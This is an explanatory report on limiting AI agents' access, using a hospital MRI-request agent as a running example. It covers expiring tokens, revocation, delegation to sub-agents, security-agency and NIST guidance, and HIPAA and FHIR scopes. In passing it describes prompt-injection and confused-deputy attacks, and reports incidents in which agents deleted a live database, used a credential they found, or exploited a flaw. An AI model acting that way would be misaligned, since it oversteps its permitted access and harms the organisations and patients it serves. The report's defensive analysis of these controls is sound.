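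Surapani and colleagues would show Dr Osei the operation, the recipient, the data involved and the sources that influenced the agent. With only the prompt "Allow this action?", she would have to guess what she was approving. They would also let her edit or narrow the request instead of only accepting or refusing it. Her approval should also cover a fingerprint of the exact document, since the agent could otherwise change the document afterwards.

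The first token expires at 14:10 without anyone having to cancel it. This is an advantage over systems that store permissions in a database and have to delete them when the task ends. *Intent, Not Just Permissions*, by Auth0, a company that sells login software, gives sample code for the database approach. For each task, the code adds entries that link the agent, the user and the permitted tools. Auth0 warns that the permissions stay if the deletion fails.

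The sample has a second weakness. It checks whether the agent may call a tool, but not for which task, so an agent with two open tasks could use either task's tools while working on the other. If the entries covered patients instead of tools, the agent could read patient 48213's notes while drafting a request for someone else. Auth0 suggests adding time limits, which would at least deal with the failed deletions.

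### What exists and what is still on paper

Token exchange, rich authorization requests and DPoP are published internet standards. Kasselman and colleagues describe SPIFFE, a system for issuing workload identities, as widely deployed. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, lists newer workload identity documents in *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)*, and all of them were still drafts in April 2026. According to the status page for IETF's *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a working group has since adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues. All these documents specify messages and fields, but none measures how well the whole sequence works in a hospital.

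Few of the tools that agents use are ready for temporary credentials. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites Astrix Security's analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. Of these servers, 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on static keys or similar personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth.

### The Agent Authenticator proposal

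Ganesan, an independent researcher, published the Agent Authenticator design in November 2026 to address the problem of keys stored on the same disk as the tokens. The design was inspired by the passkey, which replaces a password with a private key held on someone's phone or laptop, often in a secure chip that can sign messages but never releases the key. Each passkey works for one website, and the browser determines which site is asking, so a convincing fake site can't use it. Agents can't use ordinary passkeys because every login needs a human gesture such as a fingerprint.

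In Ganesan's design, a program called the authenticator runs outside the agent, controls the secure chip, and creates a different key for each service the agent uses. The software that launches the agent reads the service's address from the live connection, and the model cannot affect it. If a hidden instruction sends the agent to a fake insurer's website, there is no key for that site.

A person sets the limits by signing a "mandate" with their passkey. The mandate lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, which actions need fresh approval, whether the agent may pass work on, and when the mandate expires. It also sets the minimum hardware protection, which can range from keys held in ordinary software to keys in a secure enclave that also isolates the agent's code. For the MRI request, Dr Osei might sign a mandate that lets the agent read one patient's notes freely but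 requires approval for each submission.

The authenticator checks the mandate before it signs anything. When an action needs approval, the authenticator sends a summary to the person's phone. The person's passkey then signs a fingerprint of the exact request, so nobody can reuse the approval for a different one. The receiving service independently checks the signatures and the mandate. It also checks a counter that must rise with every request. If the counter doesn't rise, the service treats the key as copied and revokes it.

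The authenticator logs every action it signs or refuses. Each record includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so altering or deleting a record breaks the chain. Each signed request also carries the latest fingerprint, which gives the outside services evidence of what the log contained at that moment. An administrator can switch the authenticator off, but this leaves a visible gap in the log. The log is less reliable for actions that need no credential, such as editing a local file, because only the software that runs the agent reports them.

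Ganesan has not built a full version, so there are no measurements of speed, cost or usability. The paper compares the design with five real incidents involving coding agents or developers' credentials, and concludes that it would have blocked three and contained two. These conclusions are judgments, not test results, and some depend on how people behave. One incident was Shai-Hulud, a worm that stole developers' publishing tokens and used them to spread through software packages. The paper counts it as blocked partly because a person would have to approve each publication. Ganesan acknowledges that people may tire of such prompts and that only user studies can show whether they read them carefully.

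A secure chip prevents keys from being copied, but most desktop operating systems cannot prove which program asked the chip for a signature. The authenticator has to check this in software, and an attacker with administrator privileges can defeat the check. In the cloud, a key lasts for one task, but on a local machine it lasts until the mandate expires, and the design sets no maximum length for a mandate. A hospital that signed one-year mandates would have standing access again, although with keys that are much harder to steal.

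### Counting the unneeded hours

Even short-lived tokens usually outlast the work. Artis (2026), in *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards*, an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, estimates by how much. Artis imagines 100 agents that each complete 1,000 two-minute tasks a day, with a new 15-minute token for each task. Every token stays valid for 13 minutes after its task has ended:

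100 agents × 1,000 tasks × 13 minutes = 1,300,000 minutes ≈ 21,667 hours

A thousand two-minute tasks take 2,000 minutes, but a day has only 1,440, so each agent must sometimes work on more than one task at once. Dividing the total by 24 gives about 900 tokens that are still valid after their tasks have finished at any moment, compared with about 140 in use.

Artis argues that tokens which expire on completion would reduce the total to nearly zero. This requires a way to detect that the task has finished. In Artis's own pattern, tokens last five minutes by default. If they were left to run out, 5,000 unneeded hours a day would remain. If the issuer instead revoked each token when its task ended, and the revocation took 30 seconds to reach every system, about 833 unneeded hours a day would remain.

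The figure measures time rather than harm, so a token that can read a public list of drug names adds as much to it as one that can delete every patient's record. It also leaves out the chance of theft and the two minutes when the agent is working, when a prompt injection would occur. The figure can even be lower for a worse arrangement. If each of the 100 agents had one permanent key to everything, the keys would be valid for a combined 2,400 hours a day, about a ninth of Artis's total. The estimate is useful mainly for comparing different lifetimes for otherwise identical tokens.

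### Renewal and sub-agents

Some tasks take longer than their tokens last. If patient 48213 has a long history, the agent may still be reading at 14:09. In Artis's pattern, the agent can renew the token before it expires, with the same permissions or fewer, and the issuer logs each renewal. The pattern also limits the number of renewals. Without a limit, an agent could keep its access indefinitely, as an administrator can with sudo.

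The rule against wider permissions is hard to enforce because there is no standard way to compare two arbitrary requests. Suppose the first token allowed "write" and the agent asks for "read" at renewal. Lodderstedt and colleagues point out that in some systems "write" includes "read", so the second request is narrower, while in others the two are separate permissions, so the second request is for new access. The hospital's authorization server therefore needs rules for each type of request it handles, and a mistake in those rules could let an agent widen its access with each renewal.

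Delegating to a sub-agent requires the same comparison. Suppose the main agent starts a sub-agent to check whether the notes meet the insurer's criteria for a scan. The sub-agent should receive its own token that lets it read but not submit. If it used the main agent's credentials, a hidden instruction in the notes could cause it to submit something.

The standard by Jones and colleagues can record the chain of agents in the token. The token's actor field names the sub-agent, and a second actor field nested inside it names the main agent. The standard requires the records system to base its decision only on the current actor and the token's main fields, and to treat earlier actors as information only. The records system therefore can't use a suspicious agent earlier in the chain as grounds to refuse a request, so the authorization server has to check for one when it issues the token.

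Several people are trying to improve on this. In Ganesan's design, the sub-agent's mandate must be a subset of the main agent's. Artis proposes signing every handover so that any system can verify the whole chain. Two drafts address the gaps in the standard itself. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent actors across different kinds of token. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes common rules for extending and checking a chain.

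An agent can also combine data obtained with several narrow tokens to infer something that none of the data states. For example, one sub-agent might read a patient's appointments and another the patient's list of medicines, each with proper permission, and the main agent could infer a diagnosis that appears in neither. Surapani and colleagues consider this one of the main unsolved problems in the field. Checking each request separately cannot catch it, because every request is legitimate.

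### Revocation and outages

At 14:03, Dr Osei realises that she gave the agent the wrong patient and cancels the task. How soon the agent loses access depends on how the records system checks tokens. If the token is self-contained, like the one in the example, the records system verifies its signature and expiry time without contacting the authorization server, so it will keep accepting the token until 14:10 unless it receives notice of the cancellation. An opaque token is a string that contains no information about the permission, so the records system has to look it up with the authorization server. If it does this for every request, cancellation takes effect almost at once.

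A hospital can also keep using self-contained tokens and broadcast a message when it cancels one. Kasselman and colleagues recommend the Shared Signals Framework as the standard for these messages and would require recipients to act without undue delay. Under Artis's pattern, a revocation should spread in under 30 seconds, whether it covers one token, one agent, one task or a whole chain of delegation. An agent that sends ten requests a second could still make up to 300 in that time. Revoking the doctor's token doesn't necessarily cancel the new token issued in exchange for it, because token exchange creates no lasting link between the two and the hospital has to build one itself.

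Carleton's draft has no revocation message for a retired agent. The platform stops issuing signed statements for the agent, and access ends when those already issued, and any tokens obtained with them, have expired. In the draft's example, a statement lasts five minutes. If an agent exchanges its last statement for a ten-minute token just before the statement expires, access ends about fifteen minutes after the platform issued the statement. Short lifetimes therefore substitute for revocation as well as protecting against theft.

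They also make the hospital more dependent on the service that issues tokens. Artis's 100 agents would need 100,000 tokens a day, or more than one a second. If the authorization server fails at 14:02, an agent with a self-contained token can read notes until 14:10, but it cannot get the second token to submit the request. An agent with an opaque token loses access at the next lookup. Carleton recommends making the platform's signed statements as short-lived as "system availability constraints allow", which leaves each organisation to decide how long an outage it must survive.

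During an outage, the hospital can let an agent handling an MRI request stop and have a member of staff fill in the form. Keeping a permanent key as a backup would be a mistake, because that key would be standing access and would give an attacker a reason to cause an outage. An agent that supports urgent care may need a token that lasts longer, a second authorization server or a clinician ready to take over using their own login.

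### No shared way to state a task's purpose

The reason for the request, in the last row of the token's table, is the least useful field for enforcement. The records system can check each request against the patient number and document type. It can log "prior authorization for an MRI scan", but it has no general way to work out which notes that purpose justifies reading. Notes on the patient's back pain are presumably relevant, but notes on a pregnancy ten years ago may or may not be.

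Existing tokens can carry structured facts, but no widely adopted vocabulary describes a purpose that a person has approved in a form the receiving system can enforce. Surapani and colleagues identify this as the remaining gap in issuing permissions just in time. Kasselman and colleagues call the agent's task its "mission" and leave the translation from mission to permissions outside the scope of their draft. Auth0 calls the translation unsolved. For example, a request to schedule a meeting might cover only the calendar entry, or also a room booking and a message to the team.

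Rich authorization requests can include the purpose, but each system defines its own fields and values. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a way for programs to look up what a system requires instead of relying on private agreements. That would help an agent format its request correctly, but the hospital, the insurer and the agent's vendor would still need to agree on what "prior authorization for an MRI scan" allows. Until they do, each hospital has to write its own rule for which notes the agent may read, and a vendor may have to support a different rule for every hospital it serves.

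## What government security agencies ask of organisations that deploy agents

A hospital that has to write its own rules for an agent can start from *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published on 1 May 2026. The guidance is for organisations that build, sell or run agents. The partners are CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

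### A procurement agent and a stale permission

The agencies explain the risks mostly through invented scenarios. In one, an organisation has a procurement agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow that nobody considered risky, gains all of the agent's permissions, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look normal because every action appears under a trusted agent's name.

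The agencies call this a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Expiring credentials would help little here, since the attacker works through a running agent that can keep obtaining new ones. Narrower scope would help more, because a permission limited to writing to a supplier about a late delivery would not let the agent approve a payment. But approving payments is also part of this agent's job, so a patient attacker could wait for a task that included it. A second person who compared the payment with the order might still catch the attack.

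The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn against checking permissions only when a system starts up, because the system may keep relying on an outdated "allow" decision that an attacker can exploit. In their example, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account details. The organisation adds another company's scheduling component without a thorough review and grants broad access at start-up. After an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on the stored decisions and can use account-management functions that should need a new check each time. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

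A new check helps only if it covers something that has changed. If the policy decision point checks only whether the support agent may edit accounts, it will approve the edit both before and after the attack. It would also have to check whether this ticket calls for a change to this customer's account. Thomas and Sandhu wanted the same link between permission and task in 1997.

In another scenario, a malicious employee asks an agent to install a security patch on every device and clean up the firewall logs. The employee doesn't belong to the privileged IT group, but the agent can write anywhere in the file system, so it does both. An authorization server that granted only permissions that the agent and the employee both have, as in the MRI example, would have blocked the agent from deleting the logs. The agencies themselves recommend running agents where they cannot write to logs, and holding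 any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

### Demands on access

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners make more than a hundred recommendations without ranking them, and the ones about access are scattered across several lists. In the main text, they call for just-in-time credentials for "high-impact or privileged actions". Their broader advice, in an appendix on what to do before deploying any agent, is to replace static credentials with ones that expire when the job is complete, limit permissions to the exact resources, operations and times needed, and withdraw extra rights as soon as a sub-task ends. Together, these recommendations make expiring credentials the baseline for every agent, with a separate grant for anything that could do serious harm.

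Expiry at the end of the task is a stricter requirement than the ten-minute limit on the token for Dr Osei's agent. As with Artis's proposal, the hospital would have to detect when the task had finished, and the agencies don't explain how.

Agents should also give fresh cryptographic proof of their identity before every privileged call, which is roughly what DPoP does. The agencies add attestation, in which an agent proves that it is running the expected, unmodified code. Attestation could expose tampering with the code, but probably not a prompt injection, which changes the text the model reads, not the code.

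The agencies then recommend that a central policy decision point verify identity and permission for each request. This is meant to address stale decisions, but it fits badly with self-contained tokens, which are designed to be checked without a central lookup. A hospital that followed the advice strictly would look up every request and become more exposed to outages. The agencies also want agents to stop and call a person when a situation is uncertain, and to keep some functions going when others fail. They don't discuss which should take priority when the decision point is down.

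The agencies say that agents should not be able to change their own privileges. Their guidance covers this and delegation in one sentence, which ends with a condition about expiry timers and records of who granted what. If the condition applies to both privilege changes and delegation, as the grammar allows, an agent could widen its own access as long as the change expired and left a record. The agencies almost certainly meant to ban such changes outright, since a limit gives little protection if the agent can lift it. Even an outright ban would not cover the PocketOS case, because that agent used a token it had found and did not change its own permissions.

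### Who decides what needs approval

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that system designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Otherwise, a hidden instruction could cause an agent to treat a dangerous action as routine and skip approval. The agencies suggest sorting actions by potential impact, likelihood and how easy they are to reverse. They would require a review or approval before an agent resets a system, sends data out of the network or deletes critical records.

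This works best when designers can foresee what an agent might do. Andrew, the gym customer, could hardly have required approval for removing a stranger from the waiting list, because he presumably didn't know the booking system allowed it. A safer rule would require approval for anything the designers had not explicitly permitted. The agencies partly address this by advising that agents should stop and ask when uncertain, but that depends on the agent recognising its own uncertainty.

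The agencies would accept approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes. For high-stakes actions, they also want a person's approval. This recommendation is easy to miss because it appears in a list about third-party components, not in the section on human oversight.

It is unclear how much the agents' agreement would add. If three agents run on the same model and read the same referral letter, a hidden instruction that misleads one may well mislead the others. The agencies also warn that a compromised agent can exploit "trust and consensus mechanisms". Agreement would probably be worth more if a second agent used a different model and was given only the proposed action and the relevant policy. The human approver is meant to catch what the agents miss, but the agencies cite no evidence on how often approvers do so.

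### Low-risk tasks, high-impact controls

In their introduction, the agencies write that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Yet much of the document concerns high-impact actions, privileged calls and high-stakes decisions. It is not obvious why organisations that followed the introduction's advice would need guidance on these.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners ask for oversight that stops agents approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier activities on their own. One explanation is that a low-risk task can lead to a high-risk action. The Replit agent, for example, was working in development when it deleted a live database. On this reading, the controls are meant to keep agents within their permitted tasks.

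The limit to low-risk tasks may be temporary. The agencies advise organisations to begin with clearly defined low-risk tasks, increase access and autonomy in phases, and put reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency "until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature". If so, the controls for high-stakes actions would be conditions for moving on to riskier work later.

The agencies may also expect many organisations to ignore the limit. They open by observing that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so advising organisations that have already deployed them there would make sense.

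The text directly supports the first two explanations, and they are compatible, so the most reasonable reading combines them. On this reading, organisations should start with low-risk tasks, use the controls to keep agents within those tasks, and expand only when they have evidence that the controls work. The word "only" in the introduction weakens this reading because the restriction has no end date.

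Narrow permissions can also make a task less risky. An agent that can draft an insurance request but not submit it poses less risk than one that can do both. But it still reads a patient's notes, which are sensitive no matter how soon its token expires. The MRI agent therefore falls outside the agencies' current advice, even with every control in the example. A hospital that used it anyway could treat those controls as a minimum, but could not cite them as official approval.

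The advice has no legal force. The agencies describe it as general material and accept no liability for anyone who relies on it. They report no tests of the controls they recommend, alone or in combination. They acknowledge that flaws in current evaluation methods can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. That supports their caution about sensitive tasks, but it also leaves an organisation with no clear way to show that it is ready to use agents for such tasks.

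### The questions NIST put to the public

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example security systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), published in February, proposed that the NCCoE do the same for AI agents and invited comments until 2 April.

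Several of NIST's questions would also be hard for a hospital to answer. NIST asked how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict at deployment what the agent will need to do. It asked how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, and how to tie the agent's identity to that of the person who approves them. It also asked how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, and whether the user may see the result. Surapani and colleagues consider a version of that problem unsolved. NIST asked both how to prevent prompt injection and how to limit the damage afterwards, so it evidently expects some attacks to succeed.

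Booth and colleagues listed existing standards that the project might use. Besides OAuth and SPIFFE, they included the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, which automates the creation and removal of accounts across many systems. An organisation could use it to retire an agent in one step instead of removing its accounts one by one. They also listed Next Generation Access Control, which represents access rules as a graph of users, objects and their attributes, and can update them in response to events. A hospital could use it to end an agent's access to a chart when the patient moves to another doctor's care.

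The project would at first cover only agents that an organisation runs itself, because the organisation can see and control them. It might cover agents from untrusted outside sources at a later stage. Even a finished guide would therefore have been of limited use to Services Australia, because OpenAI's agent came from outside the agency.

The NCCoE received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference talk scheduled for 10 November. The centre has since released a summary of the comments, and it now invites feedback on a rolling basis on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which some American agencies now use in place of "AI".

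### What NIST treats as settled

In August, Fisher and Galluzzo, who co-wrote the concept paper, drew on the comments in a NIST article, *Back to the Future*. They argue that organisations are repeating mistakes that identity specialists have spent decades trying to eliminate.

The agencies treat it as settled that each agent needs its own identity and credentials, linked to the person or system that operates it, and that people should not lend agents their own logins. They single out financial transactions and the sharing of health information as areas where clear accountability matters most. For the same reason, they object to the common practice of running an agent on a laptop under the user's local account, where it can do whatever the user can and appears in the logs as the user.

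They are equally firm that organisations can already issue short-lived tokens that cover a narrow set of operations and work on only one system. But they acknowledge that just-in-time access is far from universal, and warn that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may exploit a flaw or find a forgotten credential. OpenAI's agent exploited a flaw at Services Australia, and the PocketOS agent did something close to finding a forgotten credential.

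The standards that NIST names cover most of the six agencies' demands on access, but not their demands on approval.

| What the six agencies ask for | What NIST points to | State |
|---|---|---|
| A separate identity for each agent | SPIFFE and OAuth | Available |
| Credentials that expire | OAuth tokens with short lifetimes | Available |
| Fresh proof before each privileged call | DPoP | Available |
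| Permission for exact operations and data | Rich Authorization Requests | Available |
| Narrower permissions for sub-agents | Transaction Tokens, which carry the limits of a request from one program to the next | In development |
| A central decision on each request | AuthZEN, a common format for querying an outside decision point | Specification exists |
| Human approval for high-impact actions | No standard | Practices still forming |

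NIST is more wary of approval requests than the six agencies are. Fisher and Galluzzo compare frequent requests to an attack on multi-factor authentication in which criminals send login prompts to someone's phone until the person accepts one to make them stop. An agent that asks too often could train its user to click "allow" without reading. They also note that the Model Context Protocol lets an agent ask its user for more information during a task, which an agent could use to request a password. The protocol's documentation warns against using the feature for sensitive information.

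The two sets of advice conflict mainly over actions that are both common and consequential. The six agencies list sending data out of the network as an example of an action a person should review. Every MRI request sends data out, so a hospital that made 300 requests a day would need 300 approvals. NIST mentions a possible compromise, a "flight plan" in which the user approves a set of planned actions together. That would reduce the number of prompts, but the agent would have to predict its own steps, and the plan might be out of date an hour after the user approved it.

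### Since August

On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens, apparently based on a draft that the August article had recommended. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. They are written for federal agencies and cloud providers, but the Drift customers faced the same problem of stolen tokens.

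In October, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for when controls fail. They include shutting down unwanted activity, checking containment before an agent resumes work, and notifying the government. The document is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but the agencies note that it may also apply to those that deploy them. Its definition of a "control incident" covers significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take, which would probably include the Medicare break-in. A hospital would need a broader definition for its own response plan, because this one excludes a leak of patient records caused by a prompt injection.

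Later that month, Booth (2026) continued the series begun by the August article, moving from common mistakes to design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Standards bodies are working on the same problems. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme at the IETF 127 meeting in San Francisco. Flanagan asks why anyone wants to identify agents at all, and what identifying them means for the people they act for. In the MRI example, a token that names both Dr Osei and her agent also helps create a detailed record of how she works.

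The NCCoE still lists its project as soliciting comments and has not yet published the practice guide it planned in February. The concept paper suggested building examples around office work, security analysis and software development, none of which is specific to healthcare or critical infrastructure.

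## Access to patient records: American law, data scopes and emergency access

The security agencies' advice is voluntary, but American hospitals work under binding rules about who may open a patient's record. The main ones come from HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. They apply to "covered entities" (health insurers, claims clearinghouses and most healthcare providers) and to "business associates", the companies that handle patient data for covered entities. A vendor that runs an agent on a hospital's records is normally a business associate. Regulators wrote most of these rules long before AI agents existed, so hospitals have to work out for themselves how the rules apply to agents.

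### What HIPAA requires

HIPAA's Privacy Rule covers what information an organisation may use or disclose, and for what purpose. A "use" happens inside the organisation, and a "disclosure" sends information outside it. For most uses and disclosures, the organisation must take reasonable steps to limit the information to the minimum necessary for the purpose.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces HIPAA, explains in *Minimum Necessary Requirement* that a hospital must write down which groups of staff need patient information, which types they need and under what conditions. It doesn't have to review each use. For routine disclosures, it can follow a standard protocol for each type of request, but it must review unusual disclosures individually. The minimum necessary standard works much like role-based access control, because it requires a hospital to decide what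 billing clerks may see but not what one clerk may see while preparing a particular bill.

HIPAA's Security Rule covers the protection of electronic records. Its access provisions are in *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A hospital must restrict access to "persons or software programs" that have been granted access rights, so the rule covers AI agents. It must give each user a unique name or number and verify that whoever seeks access is who they claim to be. It must record and examine activity in its systems, so keeping a log that nobody reads is not enough. It must also have a procedure for obtaining necessary patient information in an emergency.

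The unique identifier is for tracking "user identity", and the provision doesn't specify whether an agent counts as a user. But a hospital that let an agent use a doctor's login, which NIST advises against, would have trouble meeting the requirement.

None of these provisions makes a permission expire when a task ends. The closest is automatic logoff after a period of inactivity, which an agent that works continuously would never trigger. Logoff is also "addressable", meaning that a hospital can use an alternative if it documents why logoff would be unreasonable. According to HHS's explanation of the original rule, reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Security Regulations*, the department first proposed to require access based on context, role or user, which would still have let a hospital rely on roles alone. The final version required only unique identification and the emergency procedure,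 and moved authorization to a separate section on administration.

### Does an agent that reads a whole record break the law?

Companies that sell access controls for agents commonly claim that HIPAA's minimum necessary standard requires task-scoped permissions, because no task needs the whole record. *Towards a HIPAA Compliant Agentic AI System in Healthcare* (Neupane, Mittal and Rahimi, 2025) argues more cautiously that agents risk violating the standard without controls that adapt to the situation. The vendors' claim is true of some tasks but not all.

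The minimum necessary standard does not apply when a provider requests information to treat a patient, or when someone discloses information to a provider for that purpose. A provider may send a complete record, including parts written by other providers, according to HHS's FAQ *Minimum Necessary*. If an emergency doctor's agent requests a patient's history from another hospital, that hospital can lawfully send all of it.

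The treatment exception to HIPAA's minimum necessary standard covers requests and disclosures but not uses. HHS's *FAQ 208 Won't the HIPAA Privacy Rule's minimum necessary restrictions* confirms that the standard still applies when a hospital uses its own records for treatment. But hospitals have "substantial discretion" in applying it, and they may let staff see entire records for treatment if hospital policy explicitly allows this and includes a justification.

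An agent that drafts discharge letters can read the patient's whole chart if the hospital's policy covers that access. HHS wrote its guidance about staff and last reviewed the main page in 2013, so it is unclear whether a policy for doctors automatically covers their software. A hospital would be safer naming the agent in the policy and justifying its access separately, because the argument that doctors may need to look anywhere in the chart is weaker for a program with one known job.

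The vendors have a stronger argument when the purpose is payment. The exception for treatment does not cover disclosures to insurers, so an agent that attached a patient's whole chart to a request for an insurer to approve an MRI would probably cause the hospital to break the rule.

| What the agent does | Does the minimum necessary standard apply? | Can the agent handle the whole record? |
|---|---|---|
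| Requests a record from another hospital to treat a patient | No | Yes |
| Reads its own hospital's record to help treat a patient | Yes | Yes, if the hospital's policy allows and justifies it |
| Reads a record to prepare a bill | Yes | Only with a justification, which would be hard to write |
| Sends information to an insurer | Yes | Rarely |
| Gives patients their own records | No | Yes |

Giving the discharge agent access to the whole chart can be lawful and still be dangerous. If a hidden instruction hijacks the agent, all of it is exposed, whether or not the hospital has justified the access in writing. Vendors could reasonably argue for narrower access on security grounds without claiming that the law already requires it.

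A recent change to the Privacy Rule expressly permits disclosures to social services agencies and community organisations to coordinate one person's care, according to Hellman (2026) in *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*. These disclosures remain subject to the minimum necessary standard. An agent that arranges meal deliveries for a discharged patient could send an address and dietary needs, but probably not the surgical notes. HHS published the change on 19 November 2026, and it takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Organisations have until 19 July to comply.

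### The proposed Security Rule changes

HHS also proposed an extensive revision of the Security Rule in January 2025 but has not adopted it. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the government now lists the revision as a "long-term action" and has moved the projected date for final action from May 2026 to July 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) describes the government's dates as "not set in stone".

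HHS received nearly 5,000 comments on the proposal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. The EHR Association, the trade group for makers of electronic health records, objects in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) that the proposal would require passwords to follow the current recommendations of an "authoritative source" without naming one. Until HHS finishes, the proposed requirements are not law, and the access provisions of 2003, last amended in 2013, remain in force.

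### Reading a data scope

The law leaves most of the technical detail to hospitals and their suppliers, who have largely settled on Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR). This standard divides a medical record into "resources" of different types, such as Patient, Condition and Observation. Applications get permission to use them through SMART on FHIR, a standard that builds on OAuth and expresses each permission as a scope, which a user typically approves. *We standardized how to get health data*, by the FHIR software company Health Samurai, notes that American rules have since written this approach into law.

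A typical scope is `patient/Observation.rs`, which has three parts:

- `patient` limits access to one patient, whom the user or the records system selects when the application starts. The alternatives are `user`, for everything the signed-in user may see, and `system`, for software running without a user.
- `Observation` is the type of resource. Observations include laboratory results, blood pressure readings and smoking status.
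- `rs` lists the permitted operations, "read" and "search". The other letters are `c` for create, `u` for update and `d` for delete.

An agent with this scope can look up a patient's blood pressure but cannot record a new reading. Health Samurai warns that a token that can read observations can usually write them too. A server that enforces the scope should prevent this, but the warning is a good reason to test the server before connecting an agent.

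A hospital can narrow a scope in stages. An asterisk stands for every resource type, and newer versions of the standard allow a filter after a question mark. The last scope in the table is shortened. A real one also identifies the list of codes that defines "laboratory".

| Scope | What it allows |
|---|---|
| `user/*.cruds` | Every operation on every type of data the user may access |
| `patient/*.rs` | Reading and searching one patient's whole record |
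| `patient/Observation.rs` | Reading and searching that patient's observations |
| `patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory` | Reading and searching that patient's laboratory results |

*Understanding AI Standards in Health IT*, a page on the US government's health IT site, suggests limiting agents by time period as well as by type of data. A discharge agent might need this month's laboratory results but not those from 2009. Some servers ignore filters they don't recognise, so a search for this month's results can return every result ever recorded. Health Samurai argues that servers should reject such searches, because silently ignoring a filter can cause an improper disclosure.

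### What a scope leaves out

Even the narrowest scope in the table has no field for the task. An agent drafting a patient's discharge letter and an agent checking whether that patient qualifies for a drug trial could therefore hold identical tokens.

The scope doesn't include the purpose of the access either, although whether HIPAA allows the access often depends on it. Reading the whole record might be lawful for treatment but not for billing, and the scope would be `patient/*.rs` in both cases. The hospital therefore needs a policy decision point that gets the purpose from another source, such as the structured request described in the MRI example.

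A scope also doesn't control what happens to data after the agent reads it. Health Samurai lists questions that scopes leave open. Can the agent keep a copy, or send it to an AI company in another country? Can that company store it temporarily, or train a model on it? Can the agent infer a diagnosis and act on it somewhere the patient will never see? FHIR's separate Consent resource can record the purposes a patient has agreed to, but it doesn't force the recipient to comply. A newer resource, Permission, may help, but the standard's members are still voting on it.

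Hospitals can deal with some of this through contracts, such as a business associate agreement that forbids an AI company to train on patient data. Patients who send their own records to a consumer chatbot usually have no such protection. According to Health Samurai, HIPAA generally stops applying to those records, and weaker consumer-protection and state laws take over. This gap may soon matter more, because the new Privacy Rule will require providers to supply records through a patient's chosen health app when the providers can readily do so.

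Health Samurai's example of a technical fix is HealthClaw Guardrails, an open-source program that sits between an agent and a FHIR server. When an agent requests a patient's details, the program reduces the name to initials, masks the record number, removes the address and shortens the date of birth to the year. Health Samurai acknowledges that this does not make the patient anonymous, since a rare diagnosis and an unusual series of dates could still identify someone. But a copy leaked from the AI company would do less damage.

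### Emergency access as a precedent

Hospitals granted access on demand long before they had AI agents. Emergency access is often called "break the glass", after the glass on old fire alarms. The doctor sees a warning, gives a reason and gets access immediately. The permission is just-in-time and covers one patient, but it is reviewed only afterwards. HIPAA requires an emergency access procedure but does not specify who may use it or whether they must give a reason.

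In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs*, Røstad and Edsberg (2006) analysed a month of logs from a Norwegian hospital records system that let staff go beyond their normal permissions by giving a reason. In that month, 43% of users used this exception, and staff used it to open the records of 54% of patients. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that this was far too common to count as an exception. Many of the reasons were ready-made or uninformative, and the log was too large for anyone to check for misuse.

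Such high figures have two plausible explanations. The normal permissions may have been too narrow for the way hospitals work, with patients changing wards, specialists giving second opinions and doctors covering for one another at night. Or the exception may have been so easy to use that nobody bothered to request proper access. The percentages alone are not enough to distinguish between the two. A hospital should widen the normal permissions in the first case and make the exception harder to use in the second.

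In both cases, review stops working. If a hospital has 10,000 exceptions a month and each takes five minutes to review, the work takes about 833 hours, or five full-time jobs. The hospital will probably check only a small sample, so an employee who looks up a neighbour's record is unlikely to be caught if they type "patient care" as the reason, like everyone else.

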